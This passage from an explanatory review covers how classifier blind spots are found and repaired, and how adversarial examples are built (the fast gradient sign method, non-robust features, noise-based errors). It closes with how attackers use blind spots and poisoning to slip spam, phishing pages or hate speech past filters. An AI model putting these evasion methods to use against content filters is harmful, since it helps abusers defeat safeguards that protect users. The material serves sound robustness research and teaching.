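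For the flipped labels, the word "portable" kept appearing because the fault was in frontal views, and portable machines take frontal pictures. A developer who took the word literally might have spent weeks checking the portable machines.

The original chest-drain case would be even harder to describe this way, because the failing images are alike in having no drain. The word "tube" would appear less often in their reports and so get a very low score, which would keep it off a list of the five highest-scoring words. Developers should therefore read the lowest-scoring words as well as the highest.

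Even a correct description of a blind spot doesn't establish its cause. "Pneumothorax without a drain", for example, has at least two possible explanations. The classifier may use the drain as its cue, or untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see. X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax can help to decide between them, and hospitals have these because a drain often stays in after the lung has re-expanded. A classifier that relies on drains should raise many false alarms on these images, but one that misses untreated cases only because they are harder to see should not.

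Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that methods like Domino get their descriptions from a separate language model, which has no access to how the classifier reached its answer. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and then predict the class from those concepts alone. For chest X-rays, the concepts might include "drain visible" and "lung edge visible".

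The method first looks for the concepts that matter most to the wrong answers. For each error and each concept, it calculates:

influence = (1 − p) × D(answer if the concept is absent, original answer) + p × D(answer if the concept is present, original answer)

Here p is the model's probability that the concept is present, and D measures how far two sets of class probabilities differ. The method averages this over the errors in each true class and keeps the concepts with the most influence. It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, favouring slices whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. To explain a slice, it changes one concept at a time and reports the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to the slice.

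Finding a blind spot can separate two faults that need different repairs. If a model misses a collapsed lung because it didn't detect the lung edge, it has trouble reading the image and needs more examples of faint edges. If it detected the edge and correctly found no drain, but still answered "healthy", it has probably seen too few examples of that combination. Konforti and colleagues found both faults in a model that adds two handwritten digits. In one slice, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2. In another, it read two 1s correctly but got the sum wrong, because nearly all such pairs in training had been red and these weren't.

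They also show how an obvious hypothesis can be wrong. Waterbirds is a set of pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird, so people tend to blame errors on the background. But the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one slice of the land birds it got wrong, the problem was that it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, and those by a lake almost always were. Someone who only changed the backgrounds would have missed part of the cause.

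On four datasets with known faults, CB-SLICE had a Precision@10 between 0.78 and 1.00, while Domino's ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 on the same models. The gap was wider for whole slices. On average, 66 to 95% of a CB-SLICE slice came from the matching faulty group, compared with 2 to 53% for Domino. So the ten images a developer looks at may make the slice look better than it is. Konforti and colleagues think their method does better because it clusters only the errors, while Domino clusters correct answers too. Liu and colleagues saw signs of the same advantage in a single trial run.

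The method requires someone to supply the concepts, and a concept missing from the list can't appear in an explanation. A developer with an ordinary classifier also has to train a concept bottleneck model, whose faults may differ from those of the original classifier. Konforti and colleagues haven't tested whether their explanations lead to better repairs, and name this as future work.

### How often the slices are right

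Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point out that methods that return only errors can be misleading. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of pictures of zebras with people right. A method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the classifier always fails on such pictures. In the chest-drain case, the developer should therefore measure the error rate on all the untreated cases.

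Plumb and colleagues also wanted to know how many blind spots slice discovery misses. The misses can't be counted on real data, because nobody has a complete list of a classifier's blind spots. They therefore generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained classifiers to detect squares. They planted blind spots by mislabelling every training image that had a particular combination of features, such as a square together with a circle. They then checked that each classifier failed almost completely on the planted combinations and was about 99% accurate on everything else.

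They ran four methods on 100 such set-ups with one to three blind spots each. They counted a blind spot as found if the slices a method returned covered at least 80% of it, ignoring any slice that was less than 80% correct. They then repeated the test with photographs of everyday scenes and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
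|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot (their own) | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Even with the easier thresholds, the best method missed half the blind spots planted in photographs. On the shapes, at most 9% of the slices were false alarms, so missed blind spots were the main problem. The methods often merged several blind spots into one slice. They did worse when a classifier had more blind spots, and most did worse when a blind spot was more specific. For instance, "elephants with people" was harder to find than "zebras". Real classifiers probably have more than three blind spots, many of them quite specific. A fault planted with wrong labels may also behave differently from one that arises on its own.

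More recent work has used natural failures. For *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three computer-vision researchers went through the mistakes of several object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. The researchers defined 21 slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching mistakes to these slices and to a similar set for another task.

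The new method reverses Domino's order by starting with hypotheses in words, which a language model proposes partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of the images. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits each hypothesis. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the fit improves. It produced 102 slices, few enough for a developer to read through, and 74% of them matched one of the researchers' slices in meaning. A rival method that combined tags produced 3,666, probably too many to read through, and 36% of them matched.

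However, another language model judged these matches, and the benchmark is cleaner than real data. Zhang and colleagues replaced every detector mistake outside the chosen slices with the right answer, so no one-off errors could confuse the search.

None of these scores measures whether people draw the right conclusions from a slice. Plumb and colleagues suggested testing this by showing people a slice, asking them to write down where they think the classifier fails, and measuring the classifier's accuracy on new images that fit what they wrote. In a similar study, Johnson and colleagues later found that the slices helped people somewhat more than a simple baseline did, but people still struggled to form correct hypotheses. This fits the "portable" example, in which the method found the right images but the description was still misleading.

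### When several models work together

Finding the cause is harder when a system chains several models. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) studies one that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the photograph. A language model turns these words into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph, and a third model picks the caption that fits best.

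In one example, the detector gave "snowboard" a score of 0.96 and "skis" 0.71. The language model rated a caption about skis above one about a snowboard, presumably because it was the more ordinary sentence, but the third model selected the snowboard caption. A later model can therefore correct an earlier mistake, but it can also make good output worse, so the developer can't tell from a bad caption alone which model to repair.

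Their tool, Pandora, sorts the photographs by topic, such as kitchens or snowboarding, and trains a decision tree for each topic to predict which captions people will find unsatisfactory. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, so its branches can be read as rules. In an illustration from Nushi and colleagues, the system fails 95% of the time when less than 80% of the detector's words are right and fewer than five of the third model's captions are satisfactory.

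The questions can be about the photograph's content, which helps to show when the system fails, or about each model's state, which helps to show how it fails. Either paid workers or the system itself can answer them. The workers' answers are more accurate, but the system's own signals show which failures it could flag without help. The separate trees predicted failures better than a single tree for all photographs, and picked up errors specific to one topic.

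A rule from a decision tree shows only a correlation. If two features are correlated, the tree tends to use one and leave out the other, which may be the real cause. Nushi and colleagues suggest removing a feature and growing the tree again to see what takes its place. A more direct test is to correct one model's output by hand and see whether the captions improve. Nushi and other colleagues had already used human-supplied fixes of this kind in 2017.

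### Retraining on the errors

Once the developer has a plausible cause, the obvious repair is to add the misclassified examples to the training data with the right labels and train again. Researchers disagreed early on about how well this would work. Lakkaraju and colleagues expected the errors found by their search to be useful for retraining. Bansal and Weld favoured active learning for improving accuracy. Attenberg and colleagues warned that a training set with too many of the classifier's largest errors can harm learning, because it no longer resembles the data the classifier will be used on.

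Han, Dong and Demartini tested this kind of retraining in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021). They trained a classifier on images of birds, zebras and trains, then also gave it images of airplanes, giraffes and clocks. To find its confident errors, they compared how similar the images were in the classifier's features with how similar people's descriptions of them were. In each round, they used the descriptions to label the 100 images for which the two similarities differed most, then retrained the classifier.

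Accuracy started at 46% because the classifier couldn't get any of the new kinds right. When the researchers added only images of the new kinds, accuracy reached 83% by the fifth round. When they added whatever the search picked, accuracy took ten rounds to reach 82%. After about 200 images of each new kind, more examples made little difference.

The effect on confidence appeared sooner. At first, the classifier's wrong answers on the new kinds had an average confidence of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for its wrong answers on the familiar ones. After a single round of adding only new kinds, the difference was no longer significant, even though the classifier was still wrong on 82% of the images of the new kinds (410 of 502). Retraining had begun to turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns well before it fixed most of the errors. That is useful if the system discards low-confidence answers or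 passes them to a person. But 0.68 is above the 0.65 threshold that Han and colleagues used for high confidence, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the classifier's confidence was low every time it was wrong.

Han and colleagues also retrained the classifier on errors from the two older searches. Their own search found the most errors, but with up to 500 added images, errors from Bansal and Weld's coverage search improved the classifier more because they were spread more evenly over the three new kinds. Above 500, Han and colleagues' search did better. Variety therefore seems to matter more than the number of errors when few images are added, which supports using coverage search for retraining, a purpose its inventors didn't have in mind.

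Some evidence supports Attenberg's warning too. Over nine rounds of adding only the new kinds, the error rate on the familiar ones roughly doubled, from 29 in 508 to 59 in 526. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because a classifier that can only answer "bird", "zebra" or "train" can't mistake a bird for an airplane until "airplane" is one of its options.

The experiment is an easy case for retraining, because whole classes were missing and a few hundred labelled pictures could supply them. The chest-drain classifier already has the right classes, but it has to learn to use a faint cue instead of an obvious one that has worked well so far. A few hundred extra X-rays may not be enough when finding drains still works on thousands of others.

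### Collecting similar examples

When errors are hard to find, a developer can use the few known ones to look for more images like them. Singla, Malemir Chegini and colleagues did this in *Data-Centric Debugging* (2022) for 160 kinds of object that leading image classifiers often got wrong. They searched Flickr for each object's name and gathered about 950,000 pictures in all, many of which didn't show the object. For each known error, they added the most similar pictures from the matching search to the training data, leaving out any that were too close to a test image.

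The test set was 719 errors kept out of the search. The original classifier got all of these wrong by definition, and the repaired one got 29.6% right. A classifier retrained on randomly chosen pictures from the same searches got 20.2% right, so the similarity search itself accounts for about nine points of the gain. Almost any retraining will fix some errors in a test set made up only of past mistakes, because some were close calls.

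A test set of past mistakes also can't show new ones. Judging by the sizes of the sets, the 719 errors are all the mistakes that the original classifier made on a set of 1,668 images, and Singla and colleagues report accuracy on that set as well. It's therefore possible to work out how many of the 949 images that were right before went wrong after retraining:

| Pictures added to the training data | Old errors fixed | New errors made | Net gain |
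|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the known errors | 213 | 97 | 116 |
| Random choice from the same searches | 145 | 113 | 32 |
| All of them | 166 | 217 | −51 |

Targeted collection clearly worked best, but it introduced about one new error for every two it fixed. On the standard test images for the 160 kinds, adding the targeted pictures raised accuracy slightly, from 62.9% to 64.6%, while adding everything cut it to 49.2%.

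The equivalent for the chest-drain classifier would be to search a hospital archive for X-rays that resemble the known misses and have "pneumothorax" in the report. Someone would need to check the reports, because the search would also return those that contain "no pneumothorax".

### Changing the weights

A developer who can't get more data can give the existing examples of a slice more weight in training. Zhang and colleagues tried this in the *GH-ESD* study with a detector that did poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person. They scored each training picture by how well it fitted that description, and used a method that gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. Average precision for bicycles, a standard detector score from 0 to 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on the same bicycle pictures without the weights raised it to only 28.6, so most of the gain came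 from knowing the slice.

The scores cover all bicycles and nothing else, so they don't show whether the detector became worse at finding, say, motorcycles.

They also repaired image classifiers with slices from several discovery methods. On a set of celebrity faces, Domino and a method called FACTS both had a Precision@10 of 0.90. Yet after the same repair procedure, accuracy on the worst group was 83% with Domino's slices and 60% with those from FACTS. On Waterbirds, all the methods reached around 90%. A good discovery score therefore doesn't guarantee a good repair, and a mediocre score is sometimes enough. This makes sense because Precision@10 is calculated from only ten images, while a repair uses the whole slice.

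Giving rare images more weight is of limited use in the chest-drain case if only a handful of training images show an untreated pneumothorax. Giving each of them a hundred times the weight mostly teaches the classifier to recognise those particular patients.

### Writing new examples

For text, someone can write the missing examples. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, compared people at this task with GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. Each writer received an error that a classifier had made with high confidence, suggested a possible cause, guessed at a different cause that could lead to other errors, and wrote new labelled examples for both. In one case, a classifier had changed its classification of a film review when "haphazard" was replaced with "thoughtless".

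The new examples added only 2% to the training data. Lippmann and colleagues compared them with the plain method, which adds the same number of known errors with corrected labels. They tested two classifiers on three tasks, with two programs that altered the test texts to provoke errors. Added up over all twelve combinations, the numbers of confident errors were:

| Training data | Paraphrases | Film reviews | Questions and answers | Total |
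|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,482 | 5,266 | 6,351 | 14,099 |
| Known errors added | 2,354 | 4,876 | 5,488 | 12,718 |
| Examples by people added | 1,504 | 4,290 | 6,134 | 11,928 |
| Examples by GPT-3.5 added | 2,046 | 3,982 | 4,913 | 10,941 |

Known errors alone reduced the total by about 10%, examples written by people reduced it by 15%, and examples written by GPT-3.5 reduced it by 22%. With the new examples, accuracy on unaltered text changed by no more than about one percentage point. The human study cost $1,072 and the language model cost $46.

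People did best on the paraphrase task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and worst on the third task, judging whether a sentence answers a question. Examples from people who misunderstand a task can make the classifier worse. Several people hadn't understood the third task, and in one of the twelve combinations their examples raised the number of confident errors from 1,923 to 2,028.

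These results give some support to the idea that a hypothesis about the cause is more useful than the errors themselves. But the counts come from texts that a program had altered to provoke errors, so they are weaker evidence about blind spots in ordinary text. The main comparison also lacks a control that adds new examples on no particular theme, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the hypotheses and how much from the new text.

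The experiments support Lakkaraju and colleagues' expectation that the errors found help to repair the classifier, though relabelling them is usually the weakest way to use them. Attenberg's warning holds when the additions are careless. Bansal and Weld's claim remains open, because none of these studies compared its results with those of ordinary active learning given the same number of labels.

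### Testing the repair

Repairing one blind spot can make another one worse. Li and colleagues (2022), cited by Plumb and colleagues, found that this often happens with techniques that target a single blind spot. They named the problem after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. If training makes one of a classifier's shortcuts useless, the classifier may switch to the next easiest. For example, a pneumothorax classifier that can no longer rely on drains might use the leads of a heart monitor or the marks of a portable X-ray machine, since both are more common in very ill patients.

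This makes the low discovery rates more worrying, because a developer who has found only half the blind spots can't check whether a repair has made the other half worse. They can still test the classifier on the slices they know about, including those it handled well before the repair. For the chest-drain classifier, that means testing it on new X-rays with and without a drain, and with and without a pneumothorax, ideally from another hospital. The images with a drain and no pneumothorax are the best check on whether the classifier has stopped using drains as a cue.

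Overall accuracy is of little use for judging such a repair. Suppose the repair raises the share of untreated cases that the classifier finds from 50% to 70%, and lowers the share of treated cases it finds from 95% to 93%. In the invented test set, it now finds 70 + 837 = 907 of the 1,000 cases instead of 905. It finds 20 more patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain, but misses 18 more whose doctors already know about the collapsed lung.

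## Are adversarial examples the same as blind spots?

The cat-and-dog classifier gets a white dog wrong in an unaltered photograph. A classifier can also fail on a picture it normally gets right, after someone has changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called these altered pictures both "adversarial examples" and "blind spots", and some researchers still use "blind spots" that way.

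If adversarial examples are the same as blind spots, then attacking a classifier is an easy way to find its blind spots, and a classifier that withstands every attack has none.

### How to build an adversarial example

Take an input x whose true class is y. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that meets three conditions:

size of δ ≤ ε

true class of x + δ = y

classifier's answer for x + δ ≠ y

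For an image, δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel, and ε is the limit that the researcher sets on the size of δ. That size can be the largest change to any single pixel, or the straight-line distance between the original and changed images when each pixel counts as a coordinate. If ε is small enough, the true class can't have changed, so no person has to check it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term in much the same way.

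Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and they found one for every image they tried in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced small networks' accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, since random noise more than ten times as large made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of the answers right.

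The altered digits also caused errors in networks they weren't designed for. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, a second network trained on a completely different set of images got 43% of the digits wrong. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only 2.7%.

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in extremely rare pockets that are nevertheless close to almost every image, much as there is a fraction close to every number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, which starts with a linear classifier. This kind of classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Say that a positive total means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". To lower the total as far as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε, an attacker darkens every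 pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The total then falls by:

ε × average size of the weights × number of pixels

As an invented example, suppose a grey picture has 200 × 200 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the weighted total is 2. The usual conversion turns that total into a confidence of 0.88 that the picture shows a dog. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, which is two to three of the 255 steps in which a computer stores brightness. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but all 40,000 together lower it by 4. The total is now −2, so the classifier labels the picture a cat with confidence 0.88.

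In a picture of 10 × 10 pixels, the same attack would lower the total by just 0.01. If the attacker instead brightened or darkened pixels at random in the large picture, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.02.

A neural network has no single set of weights for its pixels, but an attacker can calculate how much the loss, the measure of error used in training, would rise if each pixel got slightly brighter. This list of slopes is the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

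altered input = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each slope. The method needs one gradient calculation instead of a long search. With ε at 0.007, it changed a leading network's answer for a photograph of a panda. With ε at 0.25, handwritten digits remained easy to read, but another network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Adversarial examples therefore resemble blind spots in that a classifier's confidence does not reveal its errors.

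The linear explanation assumes that a neural network is linear around each image, which isn't literally true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack still works in practice, which is possible if the pieces all slope roughly the same way.

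### Where the two differ

A blind spot is a group of inputs that occur unaltered, such as white dogs, whereas an adversarial example is a single input that someone built, often one that differs only slightly from an input the classifier gets right. A developer can estimate the harm a blind spot does by counting how often white dogs appear, but can't do the same for adversarial examples, because they appear only if someone makes them. White dogs also share a property that a person can name, while the altered pictures may have nothing visible in common.

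Some failures fall between adversarial examples and blind spots. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network on photographs with heavy random noise, and it got 57% of them right. It got 10% right on compressed copies of the same kind of noisy photograph. As with an adversarial example, a person can hardly tell the copies from the originals. But nobody had attacked the network, since saving a picture as a compressed file is routine, and the failure is systematic on a slice that people can describe ("compressed noisy photographs").

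### Predictive cues that people don't use

Adversarial examples and blind spots could have the same cause even if they are different. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to classifiers learning from any cue that predicts the label, including cues people can't see.

They define a feature as any number calculated from the input, such as how furry an image looks, scaled so that its average is zero. If the two classes are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful when:

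average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has done the worst possible within the limit:

average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that the attacker can reach > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but small changes to an image can cancel or reverse its effect. Ordinary training does not favour robust features over non-robust ones, so the classifier uses both.

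To find out whether non-robust features predict anything, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose images look mislabelled to a person, such as a dog labelled "cat". They picked a different class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it that class, and relabelled it to match. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

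In one version, the new class was random. In the other, it followed a fixed scheme in which, for example, all dogs were relabelled as cats and all cats as birds. The second version is the harsher test, because a classifier that learned from it to use the features people see would call every real dog a cat and get almost everything wrong.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (photographs) |
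|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class by fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new classifiers must have learned something about real dogs from altered pictures of other things, and only the alterations, which people can't see, connected those pictures to dogs.

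Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the features used by a classifier that already resisted attack. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy and some resistance to attack, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data. Their account also explains why the same adversarial example can fool several networks, since networks that learn from similar data pick up similar cues. Among five types of network, those that learned most from the fixed-scheme images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for another network.

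The replies have narrowed the claim without overturning it. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh found a small amount of visible information leaking into the random version, which could explain a little of that version's accuracy. This objection doesn't apply to the fixed scheme, where any visible information points to the wrong class. They also report that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. These don't carry over to other networks, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful. Non-robust features are therefore not the only cause of adversarial examples.

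*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how alien the features are, because some of them respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to patterns that people use. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the other objection and separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which seem to be quirks of one particular set of trained weights. It also calls these bugs blind spots, but they are nearly the opposite of the white-dog failure, which comes from the photographs and so could occur in any network trained on them.

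The work of Ilyas and colleagues supports the idea that adversarial examples and blind spots share a general cause, since the classifier that goes by fur colour also learned a cue simply because that cue predicted the labels. But fur colour is a robust feature in their sense, because turning a black dog white takes a large change to many pixels. Non-robust features work well on ordinary images and fail when someone alters the image, while fur colour fails on ordinary photographs of white dogs. A classifier could therefore lose all its non-robust features and still go by fur colour.

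### Errors under random noise

Ford and colleagues looked for the cause in the errors that classifiers make when the noise is random and nobody is aiming it. Their argument also starts with a linear classifier. Suppose that someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy versions wrong. Then the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is:

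distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 1% it is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 2.33σ away. The noise typically moves an image much farther than that, because it adds up over all the pixels. In Ford and colleagues' example, an image has 3,072 numbers and σ is 0.1. A typical noisy version is 5.54 from the original, but if 1% of the noisy versions are errors, the nearest error is only 0.23 away.

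In the invented dog picture, random noise mostly cancels out, so it needs a standard deviation of about 0.43 per pixel, nearly half the full brightness range, to cause an error one time in a hundred. An attacker who pushes every pixel in the right direction can bring the total to zero by changing each one by 0.005, which is 86 times smaller. A classifier that makes even occasional errors under random noise should therefore be easy to attack.

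Neural networks behave much like this. Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest errors they could find for several image classifiers, and the distances were close for most images. For one photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at just 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

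For noisy images, the link is mathematically proven. If any classifier, linear or not, gets at least 1% of the noisy versions of an image wrong, then at least half of those versions lie within 2.33σ of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For clean images, the evidence is only experimental, and there is at least one exception, a handwritten-digit classifier that resisted small changes after training on adversarial examples but did no better under noise.

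This argument connects adversarial examples to some blind spots. Grainy photographs taken at night are a slice, and if their grain is close to random noise, a classifier that often fails on them will also have adversarial examples nearby. But failures on white dogs don't imply nearby adversarial examples, because the difference between a white dog and a black dog isn't random noise.

Protection against small changes also doesn't extend to every slice. A classifier trained on adversarial examples got about 55% right on images with the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary classifier. Fog had a similar effect. Defending a classifier this way could therefore create a new systematic failure in bad weather.

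### Searching for blind spots by flipping answers

An attack can still help find blind spots, even if adversarial examples are not themselves blind spots. Bennette and colleagues cite Stock and Cisse, who examined the images that needed the least alteration to change a classifier's answer and found that the classifier confidently mistook street lights against a blue sky for traffic lights.

Bennette and colleagues' own search builds on this idea. The amount of change alone is a poor guide, because low-confidence answers are usually easy to flip, and ranking by it would mostly turn up known unknowns. They therefore compare each image with others of similar confidence:

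adversarial distance = change needed to flip the answer − change expected at that confidence

The change needed to flip an answer is the average difference per pixel, and the expected change comes from a smooth curve fitted to all the images. Suppose answers at confidence 0.95 usually flip after a change of 0.020. An image that flips after 0.008 has an adversarial distance of 0.008 − 0.020 = −0.012, which suggests that the classifier's answer is less well supported than its confidence implies. The oracle labels the images with the lowest distances first.

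To flip the classifier's answer for an image, the search starts with a version altered so heavily that the answer has already changed. It then moves back towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the answer changed. The search needs only the classifier's answers, so a customer can run it on a classifier bought from someone else. It takes many queries, but no labels until the ranking is complete.

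On the cat and dog images, the older searches had found errors no faster than the confidence scores predicted. This one found them at four times the predicted rate over the first 20 queries, and at more than twice the predicted rate over all 50. If the confidence scores were similar throughout, the last 30 queries must have found errors at roughly the predicted rate, so almost all the benefit came from the first 20. Bennette and colleagues suggest using the method to start a search that then learns from the errors found.

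Most of the errors were images of dogs with light fur or dogs on a light background. With no black cats to learn from, the classifier had learned to treat light colours as a sign of a cat. A tool that marks the most influential parts of an image highlighted light areas in several of these errors. The search had revealed the planted bias without any information about fur.

Bennette and colleagues had expected the fragile answers to rest on non-robust features. Light fur isn't strictly a non-robust feature, because small changes can't remove it. Their other explanation fits better. A dog misclassified as a cat still has a dark nose and other dog features, and this evidence against "cat" makes the answer easier to overturn than its confidence suggests.

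The search also uses attacks in an unusual way. An adversarial example makes a right answer wrong, but when the classifier has called a white dog a cat, flipping the answer makes it right. Nobody checked whether the altered images still looked the same to a person. The results are evidence that answers inside a blind spot can be unusually easy to flip, but not that adversarial examples and blind spots are the same.

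The original method works only on images. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek et al., 2021) extends it to other data by training a network to imitate the classifier's confidence scores. It then moves an input along this network's gradient in small steps until the real classifier's prediction changes. The paper reports that this version also finds errors faster than the confidence scores predict, but the method assumes unlimited queries to the classifier.

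### From single errors to regions and rules

Another approach is to generate many errors and see what they have in common. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) drops the limit on how much an image can be changed. It calls any realistic image that a person and the classifier would label differently an "unrestricted adversarial example". That definition includes an ordinary photograph of a misclassified white dog, so it no longer separates adversarial examples from ordinary errors. Without the limit, the true class is also no longer guaranteed to stay the same, so people have to check it.

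The first of Defuse's three steps uses one network to compress an image into 10 or 15 numbers and another to rebuild an image from them. Small random changes to these numbers alter the image's style, for example by making a handwritten 6 thinner, rather than adding noise to its pixels. Defuse keeps the new images for which the classifier's answer differs from the original image's label.

The second step clusters these images by their compressed numbers. People look at ten images from each cluster, and if the classifier is wrong on more than half, the cluster counts as a misclassification region. All the images in a region get the same label, so people don't have to label each one. In the third step, Defuse generates more images from each region and continues training the classifier on both these images and the original data.

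One region contained 50 km/h signs that a traffic-sign classifier read as 80 km/h. Slack and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers:

| Classifier | Regions found | Accuracy in the regions, before and after | Accuracy on the usual test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
| House numbers | 6 | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

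Further training on the individually labelled errors, without regions, reached only 58.3% on the digits and 65.4% on the house numbers. Some of that difference may come from the amount of training data, because a region with one label can supply hundreds of images. For the traffic signs, the small fall in test accuracy means that errors rose from 1.3% to 2.3% of ordinary images.

It's less clear how many of the regions are blind spots. The images used to measure accuracy in the regions came from the same generator as those used for the repair, so they don't show how often real inputs fall there. Some of the images were also ambiguous, such as a 6 so thin that people also read it as a 1, and misclassifying an image like that isn't much of a failure. For house numbers, an average of 67% of labellers chose the majority label inside the regions, compared with 83% elsewhere.

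For text, the equivalent of a small change is a rewording that keeps the meaning. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) found rewordings that changed a model's answer and turned them into replacement rules that work on many texts. To give an invented example, a rule might replace "can't" with "cannot". On models for reading comprehension, questions about images, and judging whether a text is positive or negative, the rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found. Retraining on reworded texts significantly reduced these bugs without lowering accuracy.

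A rule like this is closer to a blind spot than a list of altered pixels is, because it describes a slice of the data that people can recognise. Many people use "cannot" in ordinary writing, so a developer can collect unaltered texts that contain the word and compare the error rate on them with the overall rate. If the error rate on these texts is no higher, the rule is still useful to an attacker but doesn't describe a blind spot.

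### What one finding implies about the other

The existence of adversarial examples is not evidence of a blind spot. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples close to every image they tried, so finding one doesn't reveal which groups of unaltered images a classifier gets wrong. A classifier whose few ordinary errors are spread evenly across all groups has no blind spots, but an attacker could still flip every answer.

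Resistance to attack doesn't rule out blind spots either. Suppose a classifier uses only a picture's average brightness and labels the picture "cat" if the average is above 0.5. In its training data, the black dogs average 0.2 and the white cats 0.8. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.25 can't shift the average enough to flip any of these labels. Yet the classifier labels a white dog with an average of 0.8 as a cat, and changes that small can't correct the error.

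Searching by adversarial distance works when an image contains evidence against the classifier's answer and the classifier gives that evidence some weight. If the classifier ignores noses altogether, its answer is no easier to flip on a white dog than on a white cat, so the ranking doesn't separate the two and the developer has to find white dogs some other way.

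## What do attackers gain from a blind spot?

An attacker needs only one error that keeps letting something valuable past the classifier. A spammer wants email delivered, and a thief wants a fake bank page to appear in a victim's browser.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) terms for such attacks. An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, while a poisoning attack tampers with the classifier's training. A blind spot can also help an attacker who alters nothing. If a hate-speech filter has never learned to recognise hatred of dwarves, a page that preaches it gets through unaltered.

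### Access, queries and repetition

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can calculate gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send it inputs and see its answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case.

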